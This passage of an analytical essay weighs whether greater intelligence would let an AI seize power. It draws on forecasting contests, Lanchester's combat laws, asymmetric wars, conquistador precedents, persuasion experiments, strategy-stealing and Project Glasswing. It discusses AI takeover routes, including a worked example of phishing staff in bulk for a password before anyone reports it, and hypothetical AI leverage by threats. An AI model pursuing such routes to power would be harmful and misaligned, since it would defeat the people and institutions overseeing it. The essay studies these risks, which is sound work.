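| Lawyers and judges | about 0.9 | 568,000 |
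| Doctors | about 1.2 | 640,000 |

If the scores follow a bell curve, an average chief executive of a large firm did better than about 80% of men, and an average doctor better than about 88%. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%. They doubt that firms are making a mistake, given how much firms pay.

The scores are weak evidence for this. Medical schools choose students largely by their marks, so doctors would score highly even if marks had little to do with curing people. Boards choose chief executives for many qualities at once, such as intelligence, stamina, charm and knowledge of the trade. Suppose there are twelve such qualities, all equally important and unrelated. A person who is three standard deviations above the mean overall will on average be 3/√12, or about 0.87, standard deviations above the mean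 in each. That is almost exactly the score of the large-firm executives, yet in this example intelligence matters as much as every other quality and its value never diminishes.

The table also contains some evidence against Barak and Edelman. They count taking more people into account as part of a longer horizon, and running a large firm requires more of this than running a small one. But executives of larger firms had both higher scores and higher pay than those of smaller firms.

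Even a perfect study of Swedish men would reveal little about much larger differences in ability. Walking speed hardly affects which adults can take a job thirty miles away, but having a car matters a great deal. A faster car, though, doesn't help if there is no road. Differences among people can't show whether an extremely capable planner's advantage would be like having a car or like having a faster car where there is no road.

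AI Impacts accepts part of the argument. It says that how chaotic a system is matters more than the length of the horizon, and that chaos reduces the benefit of each extra bit of intelligence, though people still need skill to find good rules of thumb and use them well. It also suggests that chief executives may give up some intelligence for charisma, which would explain the Swedish scores. It concludes that the gap between humans and a superintelligence may be smaller than one might expect, but that Barak and Edelman haven't shown it to be close to zero. That seems right, because people are bad at many things that aren't chaotic, and some intelligence is useful even where there is chaos.

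### AI forecasters catch up with the best people

Forecasting contests directly test part of this dispute. In April 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially teams using simple software. They thought much of the error in such forecasts was unavoidable, and that skilled people were already close to the best accuracy possible.

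In October 2025, the best human forecasters were clearly ahead of the best language model. Researchers often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported a score of 0.081 for superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments, and 0.101 for the best language model. This is roughly the difference between giving a probability of 72% and 68% to whatever then happens.

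In early 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the gap between LLMs and superforecasters at 0.017, about a year's progress for the models, and projected that it would close around November. In July, ahead of that projection, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked slightly above them on questions from prediction platforms, which often concern one-off events.

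Bastani's team last collected superforecasters' answers in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for the different questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that these superforecasters worked mostly alone and updated little, whereas they normally discuss and revise their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the limited discussion and updating is a real weakness in the test.

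The contestants had also seen a prediction platform's market price for each question. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared 527 sets of forecasts with those prices and found that 442 were significantly worse. None was demonstrably better after allowing for the number of comparisons, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Matching the superforecasters on these questions therefore means doing about as well as, or slightly better than, someone who simply copied the price.

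Contests against current human forecasters avoid the problem of old answers. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time on 5 September 2026, and that other AIs came second and fifth. The winning AI's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and about two thousand dollars on it. However, the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best.

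Metaculus also runs a comparison between its professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' scores, where zero means that the two teams did equally well:

| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
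| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead in summer 2026 was far too small to be statistically significant, though four of the ten professionals finished above every bot.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has survived so far, since AI has matched human forecasters but not meaningfully outperformed them. Their reason for it is harder to assess, because equal scores could mean that both have reached the limit of what can be predicted, or that AI is still improving and is about to pass humans. If AI scores stop rising near the human level over the next few years, that would suggest a limit. The latest change in Metaculus's figures is too small to show which is happening. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) says that there is a limit to how predictable societies are, but that nobody yet knows where it lies.

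### How far ahead the evidence reaches

Nearly all these results concern weeks or months. The Metaculus Cup questions covered about four months. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, told Hindustan Times that he thinks human judgement still has an edge over periods of years, but good AI forecasters haven't existed for long enough to test this. ForecastBench (2025) asks for some forecasts at eight horizons, from a week to ten years, but nobody can score the ten-year forecasts until the mid-2030s. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also leaves open whether AI's accuracy on clear, short-term questions will carry over to vaguer, long-term ones.

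*TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) tested ten language models on 150 questions from the betting exchange Kalshi, asking for a forecast at five points between each market's opening and its close. Half the markets lasted more than 89 days. With web search, Claude Opus 4.5 had about 17% less error than the market price at the start, but 14% more by halfway and 83% more just before the close.

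The model did best against the market when the outcome was furthest away, but this doesn't show that its own forecasts were better early on, so it doesn't necessarily contradict Barak and Edelman. The market was also improving. Few people may have traded at the start, while by the end the price reflected a great deal of news. Lee and colleagues give no margins of error.

Forecasting skill can still matter many months ahead. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters were as reliable at telling which events would happen 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters were at 60 days, a fifth of that horizon. In the pinball game, five times the precision adds only one bounce. Some political and economic questions must therefore be much less chaotic than the ball's path, at least for most of a year.

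A planner also needs a different sort of prediction from those in most forecasting contests. A general deciding whether to attack has to know what would happen if she did and if she didn't, but she will see only one of those outcomes. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such "if" questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them around November 2025. Experts there thought AI was still behind superforecasters at this. The institute has begun to use Freeciv, a strategy game about building a civilisation, because researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

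Forecasters can also all be wrong in the same direction. According to Astral Codex Ten, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI's progress every year. One of its examples is a forecast from summer 2026 of only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous problems in mathematics, before the end of the year. A run of errors in the same direction suggests that the forecasters could have known more than they did.

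Even a slight edge in forecasting can matter a lot when decisions repeat. A person who wins 52% of even bets instead of 50% will hardly notice the difference in an evening. After 1,000 bets of one pound each, she can expect to be £40 up, and she will be ahead about nine times in ten. A trader on a betting exchange can make that many bets, but a planner who stakes everything on one attempt to seize power gets only one, so the same edge raises the chance of success by just two percentage points.

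## Resources, access and time as limits on intelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor think the gap between knowing what to do and being able to do it will limit AI, however intelligent it becomes. Similarly, a market trader may know for certain that it will pour on Saturday and that every umbrella in town will sell by noon, but she can't profit from her forecast if she has no money to buy umbrellas or the council won't give her a stall.

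### Power as something other people grant

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that what matters about AI is its power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, rather than its intelligence. People have far more power than their ancestors did ten thousand years ago, with much the same brains. No Roman emperor could summon an ambulance, but a teenager with a phone can, because other people built the telephone network, trained the crew and agreed to send them to anyone who rings.

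Many accounts of an AI takeover assume that a more capable system is automatically more powerful. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, dkalish considers this step from capability to power the main point of disagreement, since Narayanan and Kapoor think institutions can prevent it. They expect companies to test a system on unimportant work before trusting it with anything that matters.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, add that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. A program that rewrites itself to think twice as fast still has the same bank balance and passwords. Institutions can also hold back better technology for decades, even when the delay is obviously harmful. Their example is air traffic control, which still relies on technology from the mid-twentieth century.

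In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) observes that physicists are not running the world. Presidents are powerful mainly because many people accept their authority and cooperate with them. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, although having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel therefore expects automated companies to outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways, which is a different worry from a single AI outwitting the world.

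The strongest version of this view is that other people decide whether a plan can go ahead. A planner needs access before it can gather resources, and resources before it can carry out most plans, and someone else can refuse at each stage. More intelligence improves the plan, but the planner still has to get past those people.

Narayanan and Kapoor call their position a prescription as well as a prediction, writing that the limits are "(and should be)" external. Such limits can depend on people upholding them. For example, a rule that two managers must sign every large payment stops fraud only while both read what they sign.

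*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, argues that intelligence has always gone together with power, even if intelligence alone isn't enough. Powerful people can't raise their own intelligence, so they hire physicists, and a computer could hire both people and other AIs. The reply also criticises Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI is in no useful sense more intelligent than people acting with its help. That claim is close to true by definition, because any improvement in the AI also counts as an improvement in the person using it. A driver who always obeys his satnav navigates as well as it does, even though the satnav chooses the route.

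Kapoor and Narayanan have since clarified the scope of their argument about slow institutions. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they accept that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. But they point out that someone planning a biological attack would still need materials, specialised equipment and practical skill that is hard to pick up from instructions. Slow institutions therefore protect much better against sudden mass unemployment than against crime, while the need for physical resources gives some protection against both.

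### Hoel's late starter and lone conqueror

Hoel illustrates the importance of resources with StarCraft, a computer game in which players gather minerals, build armies and attack one another in real time. In *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, he grants that a superintelligence would win from an equal start. But he thinks great human players would probably beat it consistently if it started 30 seconds late, because its workers would mine no faster than theirs even if it thought a hundred times faster.

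Hoel offers no games as evidence, and arithmetic suggests that either side could win. Suppose a good player's economy doubles every three minutes. Her 30-second head start makes it about 12% larger than a rival's growing at the same rate (2^(1/6) ≈ 1.12). If the late starter wastes less and doubles its economy every two and a half minutes, it catches up three minutes into her game. She would have to win before then or do enough damage to slow it down. A head start helps most when both sides grow equally fast or when the leader can attack early.

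Hoel's other example is an imaginary game called Conquer the World, in which a lone agent must conquer every nation on Earth without dying. He compares it to a StarCraft game in which one side has a single worker and the other side's bases cover the whole map. He thinks no strategy can win consistently.

This is very plausible as long as the agent stays alone, but successful conquerors didn't. One of Hoel's readers says Genghis Khan and Alexander came close, but that both began as princes with vast resources. That is true of Alexander, but Genghis Khan's clan abandoned his family after his father died, so he had to gather most of his followers himself. Another reader thinks people will give an AI control because letting it make decisions will be so tempting. A commenter on Patel's essay points out that thousands of nearly identical copies of one AI could work together, and such a group would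 be alone only in the sense that it had no human allies.

Hoel's word "consistently" also makes his claim weaker than it sounds. An agent that conquered the world in one attempt out of twenty would not win consistently, but it would still be dangerous.

### Talking one's way in

If a planner can win resources and access, starting without them matters less. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* argues that an agent better than humans at planning, persuasion and coordination can use those abilities to take control of resources and institutions. Persuasion is the easiest of these to test. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They stressed self-interest because earlier tests had required little of participants. Some only had to say whether they believed a claim, and others had to give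 a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do without persuasion.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, by Hackenburg and colleagues, reports the largest experiment on AI persuasion of 2025. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. On average, a conversation moved people about 9 points towards the model's side on a 100-point scale. The researchers estimated that a model using every method that worked would move people by about 16 points, or 26 if they had disagreed at the start. Extra training for persuasion raised the effect by up to 51%, while tailoring the argument to the individual helped much less. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

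AI persuasion had less effect where people had already heard the arguments many times. Lin and colleagues, in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), ran an experiment with about 2,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. An AI model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In similar experiments before elections in Canada and Poland, the shift was about 10 points.

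Unlike these two experiments, the one in Salvi and colleagues' *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025) was a contest between AI and human persuaders, in which 900 people took part in short online debates. When GPT-4 knew a few facts about its opponent, such as age and politics, it was the more persuasive side in 64% of debates, not counting ties. *AI is Not Normal Technology* uses this result against Narayanan and Kapoor. But the human debaters had no special training, and people lose nothing by changing their minds in such a debate.

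A quiz in Schoenegger and colleagues' *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025) comes closer to the prediction, because wrong answers cost people money. Some of the 1,242 participants answered questions for a bonus while a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to steer them. The human persuaders also earned a bonus if they succeeded. When the persuader pushed a wrong answer, quiz takers chose it about 46% of the time with Claude and 35% with a human. They didn't know they were acting against their own interests, but the same is true of people who give their password to a caller pretending to be from their bank.

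AI can evidently beat ordinary people at changing minds and at misleading others when little is at stake. None of these four experiments tested it against experienced salespeople or con artists with a great deal at stake, so they don't refute the prediction. But they make the prediction look less likely to hold than it did in early 2025, particularly as the models tested are now well out of date.

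*AI is Not Normal Technology* also lists suicides that people have linked to long conversations with chatbots. These cases are a serious reason for caution, but without a comparison group they can't show how much a chatbot contributed, or whether an AI could cause such harm on purpose.

A planner that wants to get into an organisation may need to persuade only one person in it. Suppose one employee in 1,000 would give a password to a stranger with a good story. If the planner tries 5,000 people, the chance that at least one agrees is above 99%. But suppose one employee in 100 would report the approach, and the first report ends the attempt. If the planner contacts people one at a time, it gets a password before anyone reports it only about one time in eleven. Becoming twice as persuasive raises this to one in six. The planner would do much better by sending all 5,000 messages in the same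 minute, before anyone can react. Its chances therefore depend on how quickly the organisation can respond, as well as how gullible the staff are.

Once a planner is inside, later steps are often easier. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, for example, the models that broke into the Zero Energy network had started further in than the designers intended.

### How much quality a larger force can absorb

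Force decides some contests. During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out how much better each fighter on a smaller side has to be to make up for the difference in numbers, and found that it depends on how the two sides fight.

Ten children have a snowball fight against thirty in an open playground, and anyone who is hit drops out. Everyone can see and aim at everyone else. Let A and B be the numbers still playing on each side, and let a and b be the rates at which one child on each side hits opponents. The thirty lose players at the rate aA and the ten at the rate bB:

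dB/dt = −aA and dA/dt = −bB

Multiplying the first equation by bB and the second by aA makes the right-hand sides equal, so aA² − bB² stays constant throughout the fight. The sides are evenly matched when it is zero. A side's strength is therefore proportional to the skill of its members and to the square of their number, which is Lanchester's square law. The ten children are outnumbered three to one, so each needs to be nine times as effective as an opponent for the sides to be evenly matched. If all the players are equally good, the thirty will win with about 28 left, since √(900 − 100) ≈ 28.

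If the fight moves into a corridor so narrow that only one child from each side can throw at a time, the larger side's other 29 children have to wait, so it can't concentrate its throws. Each child on the smaller side then needs to be only three times as good. This is called the linear law, and it also applies when both sides throw blindly over a wall, because a larger crowd throws more snowballs but is also easier to hit.

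| Outnumbered by | Effectiveness needed, linear law | Effectiveness needed, square law |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 2 times | 4 times |
| 3 to 1 | 3 times | 9 times |
| 5 to 1 | 5 times | 25 times |
| 10 to 1 | 10 times | 100 times |

Lanchester thought the linear law described ancient hand-to-hand fighting and the square law described modern battles with aimed fire. If so, modern weapons make numbers more important, which makes it harder for a small force of brilliant fighters to win.

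The battle of Iwo Jima in 1945 is the best-known case in favour of the square law. About 73,000 Americans landed against about 21,500 dug-in Japanese soldiers. J. H. Engel showed in 1954 that the law could closely reproduce the daily number of American troops still fighting. He calculated that each Japanese soldier was about five times as effective as each American. The Japanese were outnumbered 3.4 to 1, so under the square law they needed to be between 11 and 12 times as effective to match the Americans, and they lost. But Engel had no daily figures for the Japanese side, and he chose the two effectiveness rates to fit the data he did have. The figure of five also includes the value of the bunkers.

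Later tests with daily figures for both sides gave the laws less support. Lucas and Turkes, in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (2004), found that none of the basic laws fitted either of these Second World War battles particularly well or did consistently better than the others. The basic laws leave out the fact that real armies retreat, run out of fuel and keep units in reserve. They help explain why numbers can matter so much, but they are not a reliable way to predict the result of a battle.

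They also show where planning can help most. Suppose the thirty children arrive in three groups of ten, and the small side fights one group at a time. Under the square law, the three groups have a combined strength of 3 × 10² = 300 instead of 30² = 900, so the small side needs to be only three times as good rather than nine. If it could meet the thirty in nine equal groups, it could match them without being any better at throwing. A clever planner would gain more from splitting up the enemy than from improving its aim, but it would still need some way to split them up.

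### How often weaker sides win wars

In *How the Weak Win Wars*, the political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft (2001) studied wars between unequal sides from 1800 to 1998. He measured each side's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces, then halved the stronger side's figure because it usually has other commitments. He included only wars in which the stronger side was still at least five times as powerful. The weaker side won nearly 30% of these wars, and it won more often as time went on.

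The gaps were not always as large as "five times" suggests. A country with 3.2 times as many people and 3.2 times as many soldiers as its opponent meets the threshold, because 3.2 × 3.2 is just over 10, and half of that is just over 5. Some of these wars may have been no more uneven in numbers than the snowball fight.

Arreguín-Toft argues that a weaker side does well when it takes a different approach from the stronger side. A side using a direct approach tries to destroy the enemy's ability to fight, usually by defeating its army, while a side using an indirect approach tries to destroy the enemy's will to fight, as guerrillas do when they ambush patrols and avoid battle. If both sides choose the same approach, the stronger one can use its full strength and should win quickly. If their approaches differ, the war drags on, and people in the stronger country, who expected an easy victory,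 lose patience.

A reading note by the French Ministry of Defence (2013) reproduces the results from his later book, which covers 1800 to 2003. The numbers of wars in the last column follow from the percentages:

| Approaches | Wars | Weaker side won | Wars won by the weaker side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 151 | 23.2% | 35 |
| Opposite | 22 | 63.6% | 14 |

The lower row covers only 22 wars, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 43% to 80%, but even 43% is well above 23%. According to an article from the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences, the wars with opposite approaches also lasted significantly longer, as expected if the explanation is right.

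However, a different approach can't explain most of the upsets, because both sides used the same approach in 35 of the 49 wars that the weaker side won. Another possible explanation, which Andrew Mack suggested in 1975, is that the weaker side often cares more because it is fighting for survival and the stronger side isn't. Arreguín-Toft objects that strong countries often convince themselves that a great deal is at stake, and that Mack's theory can't explain why weak sides win more often now than they used to.

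An indirect approach requires resources as well as a good strategist. Guerrillas need somewhere to hide, such as mountains or a friendly country across the border, and a population willing to feed and inform them. Countries that had these resources may have been harder to conquer for other reasons, so part of the difference in the table may be due to geography rather than strategy. Guerrillas also leave their farms and families within the enemy's reach. The Boers took that risk in the South African War of 1899–1902, which they lost, and as many as 28,000 of their women and children died in British concentration camps.

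In many of these wars, the weaker side counted as the winner if the stronger one gave up and went home. North Vietnam outlasted the United States but never came close to conquering it. The figures are good evidence that a much weaker side can avoid defeat, but little evidence that it could win Hoel's Conquer the World. We also can't tell from them what intelligence contributed, since nobody measured which side had the better planners.

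### Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque

In *Cortes, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo describes three expeditions from the early sixteenth century in which a small group conquered. He was arguing against the view that a single group could take over the world only if it began with more power than everyone else combined, or grew much faster than everyone else for a while.

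Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with roughly 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with fewer than 200 men. Afonso de Albuquerque set out to control Indian Ocean trade for Portugal by seizing the ocean's main ports. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers and was outnumbered in most of his battles, although he got more support from home than the two Spaniards did. His attack on Aden failed in 1513 and he did not secure Hormuz until 1515, so Kokotajlo is generous in writing that he had completed his plan by 1513.

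Disease is the most obvious objection. Smallpox swept through the Aztec capital in 1520, and an epidemic had probably reached the Incas before Pizarro did. Kokotajlo replies that disease played no part in Albuquerque's success, so it can't have been essential to European conquest in general. This is a reasonable point about Asia, but it doesn't show that Cortés or Pizarro could have won without disease. In *Predictions/questions about conquistadors*, written before he had read further, Kokotajlo guessed that disease had helped Pizarro mainly by killing soldiers and setting off a civil war. Even on that account it helped a great deal, because under Lanchester's arithmetic a small army benefits greatly when its enemy is already split in two.

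Cortés also had many more than 500 people on his side by the end. Native allies made up the great majority of the army that besieged the Aztec capital, and the most important came from Tlaxcala, a state hostile to the Aztecs. When the Aztecs drove Cortés out of the city in 1520 and killed hundreds of his men, Tlaxcala took in the survivors. The conquest can be described as a small force defeating an empire or as a large local revolt with Spanish help, and the second description leaves less for Cortés's cunning to explain. But he had to win those allies and keep them after that defeat, so his case supports the reply that a planner can acquire resources it didn't start with.

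The Europeans also brought things that nobody in the Americas had. Kokotajlo ranked steel armour first, ahead of horses, steel weapons and guns, though he gave himself only a 20% chance of getting the whole order right. Cortés invented none of these. Like the tanks in Yudkowsky's Russian example, they owed little to the intelligence of whoever used them. An AI that relied on human factories for its equipment would not automatically have the same advantage over the people who ran those factories.

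Many of the surviving descriptions of the conquest come from the winners. Gardiner notes in *The Aztec Empire* that Spanish accounts presented it as a just war and portrayed the native population as childlike. Writers who wanted to justify the conquest had reason to make the Spaniards look bolder, and their allies less important, than they were.

Other Spanish expeditions failed. In 1520 the governor of Cuba sent Pánfilo de Narváez to Mexico with around a thousand men to arrest Cortés. Cortés defeated him in a night attack and persuaded most of his soldiers to change sides. Eight years later Narváez led about 300 men into Florida. Like Cortés, he had steel and horses, but only four members of his party ever reached Mexico. Without a count of all such expeditions, nobody can say what chance of success Cortés had when he landed.

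Kokotajlo later read several history books and reported in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* that his overall opinion hadn't changed. He is right that a small force doesn't need to match everyone else's combined power if it can turn some of them against the others. But we can't separate the effect of good planning in these cases from the effects of better equipment, disease or luck.

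### Experiments that nobody can hurry

A planner can sometimes win new allies, as Cortés did, but can't recover lost time. Some facts can be learned only after something has grown, matured or worn out, and thinking faster doesn't speed up those processes.

Suppose a cheesemaker wants to know which of 15 amounts of salt is the smallest that keeps her cheese from spoiling, and each cheese takes a year to mature. If she makes one cheese a year, starting with the least salt, she may need 15 years. If she instead tests the middle of the remaining amounts each year, she needs four years, because each result halves the 16 possible answers (one of the 15 amounts, or none of them). With enough milk and shelf space, she could make all 15 cheeses at once and know after one year.

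Her clever method saves 11 years and extra milk saves 14, but neither gets her an answer in less than a year. Once she has enough milk to make all 15 cheeses together, the clever method no longer helps.

She could get the result in less than a year only by finding something that predicts it early, such as the number of bacteria in the cheese after a week. Engineers do this when they heat a plastic part to see how it will age. The method works only if heat affects the plastic in the same way as years of ageing, and somebody has to check that on parts that really are old. Knowledge can therefore replace waiting when people already know how a quick test relates to the slow result.

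*AI is Not Normal Technology* gives the program AlphaFold as an example of how much time prediction can save. Working out a protein's shape in a laboratory can take months or years. Attempts to predict shapes had been stuck at around 40% accuracy until AlphaFold reached about 90%, which has let biologists skip a great many experiments. But AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 structures that people had measured over several decades. A planner in a field without such data has to run the experiments itself or persuade others to run them.

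How far an AI is limited by time depends on its plan. Breaking into a computer network takes hours, and each step gives an immediate result. Developing a new vaccine or building a new kind of factory takes at least months, and other people may notice the work. An AI can avoid this delay by choosing a plan that relies only on existing knowledge, as a thief does when he uses an ordinary ladder.

### What a better map is worth

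A driver wants to reach a farmhouse that is 60 miles away by the shortest road. With a good map she needs petrol for 60 miles, but without one she might drive 90. The map can save her 30 miles' worth of petrol, so within that range knowledge and fuel can replace each other. But no map will get her there if her tank holds enough for only 50 miles, and a full tank won't help if she doesn't know which farmhouse she wants.

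The other cases follow the same pattern. Strong fighters can make up for small numbers, but a side with nobody left can't win. The cheesemaker can use a better method or more milk, but she still needs at least one cheese and one year. A large army can fight for years without result if its generals don't understand what would make the enemy give up. Extra intelligence is therefore worth most to a planner that has enough resources to act but is using them badly.

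Intelligence can help someone get more resources, but only if they can reach people who have them. A driver with petrol for 50 miles may still complete a longer trip if she meets someone with petrol and has money or a convincing story to get some. Cortés gained allies because he met the Tlaxcalans. A program as isolated as the provability oracle can't contact anyone, and making it more intelligent doesn't change that. If it had an email account and a little money, it could begin to trade, and more intelligence would then help.

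If a planner can double its money every month, taking away half of it delays the planner by one month. Cutting off access completely can therefore work much better than restricting it.

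## Opponents who learn and use the same tools

A planner with resources, access and time can still lose if the opponent finds its shortcut, blocks it or copies it. Whether that happens depends on the opponent, because a capability gap is always between two particular planners. A bookkeeper with a pocket calculator can do long division faster than anyone working by hand, but the calculator gives no advantage over a rival who also has one.

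### A human manager with AI engineers

Barak and Edelman think that people who imagine a battle between AI and humans usually make the mistake of comparing the AI with people today. By the time an AI can plan years ahead, people will have AI tools that write programs, design proteins and look for security flaws, and the AI would have to be more powerful than people with those tools.

Barak and Edelman compare a firm that has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers to one staffed entirely by AI. Suppose both make bicycles. AI designs the frames and writes the software in both, so the firms differ mainly in who decides whether to open a factory in Poland or stop making children's bikes. Barak and Edelman expect the all-AI firm to have little advantage, if any, because they think intelligence helps least with long-term decisions. They also think an AI adviser should have to explain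 its proposals in terms the manager can check, such as that selling one model at a loss would gain market share.

Their argument only works if the tools people can safely use are nearly as good as the system those people are competing against. One reason they give for expecting this is that researchers may be able to extract the useful parts of a long-term planner without its goals. Another is that checking an answer is usually easier than finding it. This holds for a bridge design, but a manager can't quickly check a ten-year strategy, so the second reason is weakest for the decisions that distinguish the two firms.

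The essay also dates from the time of GPT-3, when AI had done little that required a long series of actions, except in games. Since then, models have worked alone for about 15 hours to break into the AI Security Institute's test network. AI may therefore become able to do more of a manager's work than Barak and Edelman expected.

### What happened to human-engine teams

According to Verdict, the world champion Garry Kasparov promoted "advanced chess" after Deep Blue beat him. In this form of the game, each side is a person playing with a program. Barak and Edelman report that such teams consistently beat engines playing alone in the 1990s and 2000s. They know of no major tournament for these teams since AlphaZero appeared, presumably because the human would add nothing.

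Stafford, in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, puts the highest human chess rating ever at 2,882 and the best engines above 3,600. Under the Elo formula, a gap of more than 718 points means the best human should expect to score fewer than two points in 100 games against one of these engines.

Suppose a player disagrees with her engine about ten moves in a game. If she is right about six of them, they play better as a team when she overrules it. If the engine improves until she is right about only one, she does better to accept all its moves. Her judgement no longer helps, but anyone who has the same engine and trusts it still plays as well as the engine alone.

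If AI became clearly better at deciding where to build factories, the firm with a human chief executive would lose business unless she handed those decisions over. Her firm could keep up by giving them to an AI she trusted, but it would then be much like the all-AI firm.

Management differs from chess in ways that should keep people useful for longer. A chess engine can learn from millions of games, whereas a chief executive makes a few big decisions, and their results take years to appear. A manager may also know that her best designer is about to resign, and some suppliers will only deal with a person they have met. A firm's owners also have to decide what they want, while the rules of chess define winning.

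None of this guarantees that people will always add something. It may even make it harder to notice when they stop, because a manager whose judgement no longer helps won't find out as quickly as a chess player who loses a game. According to IT Brew's *Anthropic’s Glasswing spreads its wings*, Gunter Ollmann, chief technology officer of the security company Cobalt, said in 2026 that AI and human experts together were far more effective than either alone. Chess players could have said the same in 2000, when human help still improved a computer's play.

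### Copying the other side's strategy

People might also keep up with a stronger planner by copying it. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano imagines that AI with goals unlike ours controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. Suppose people divide into 99 groups, each as good as the AI at gaining influence. Jessica Taylor had argued that, by symmetry, each group should end up with as much influence as the AI. People would then keep about 99% of the total.

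The assumption is that for any strategy the AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has an equivalent one. The influence must be flexible, meaning that, like money, it can be used for whatever its owner later decides she wants.

The name comes from the proof that the first player can win at Hex. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first could make any move and then use that strategy herself. Real competition isn't symmetrical in this way, so the proof doesn't apply to it. In the comments on his post, Christiano says he meant the assumption as a step in other arguments, and that he would welcome a separate name for the research goal of making it true.

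Even perfect copying can come too late. Suppose everyone's wealth doubles each year, until the AI with 1% finds a method that doubles its own wealth every six months. Its share grows until the others copy the method, then stays where it is:

| Years before the others copy | AI's share of all wealth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 2% |
| 3 | 7% |
| 5 | 24% |
| 7 | 56% |

A secret that lasts a year hardly matters here, while one that lasts seven years gives the AI a majority.

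Wei Dai, another writer on AI safety, objected in the same discussion that people might see an AI's more complex or subtle strategies but not understand them well enough to copy them. Christiano answers that people would have their own AI to do the copying, and that it would know as much as the rival AI about which resources were useful. They would need to be able to trust that AI, and if making it trustworthy also makes it slower or less capable, the copied strategy will be worse than the original.

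Some strategies work only for some goals. If two flatmates are arguing about the rent and one of them never feels the cold, that flatmate can threaten to break the boiler unless he gets his way. The other could make the same threat, but only he would suffer if the boiler broke. An AI that doesn't need food or clean air would have a similar advantage over people.

The 99 groups may also quarrel with each other, or obey laws that the AI ignores. Some people would rather spend their money now than have influence later, and Christiano worries that others will hand their resources to an untrustworthy AI because it seems like a good idea at the time.

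Copying an attacker's methods is least useful when attacking is easier than defending. A woman who works out that a burglar got into her house through a window needs to mend it before he or someone else gets in the same way. For a defender in this position, repairing weaknesses quickly matters more than having the attacker's skills.

### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

Software security is a good test of this, because attackers and defenders can use the same AI models to look for the same flaws. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It withheld the model from the public and, through Project Glasswing, gave access to selected organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could repair important software first.

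Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update of 22 May 2026 reports that Anthropic and about 50 partners had already found more than ten thousand software flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version using an older model.

Open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain, improved more slowly. By that date, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

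Anthropic (2026) also keeps a public count of its open-source findings. On 2 November it stood as follows, for flaws of every severity:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed | 629 |

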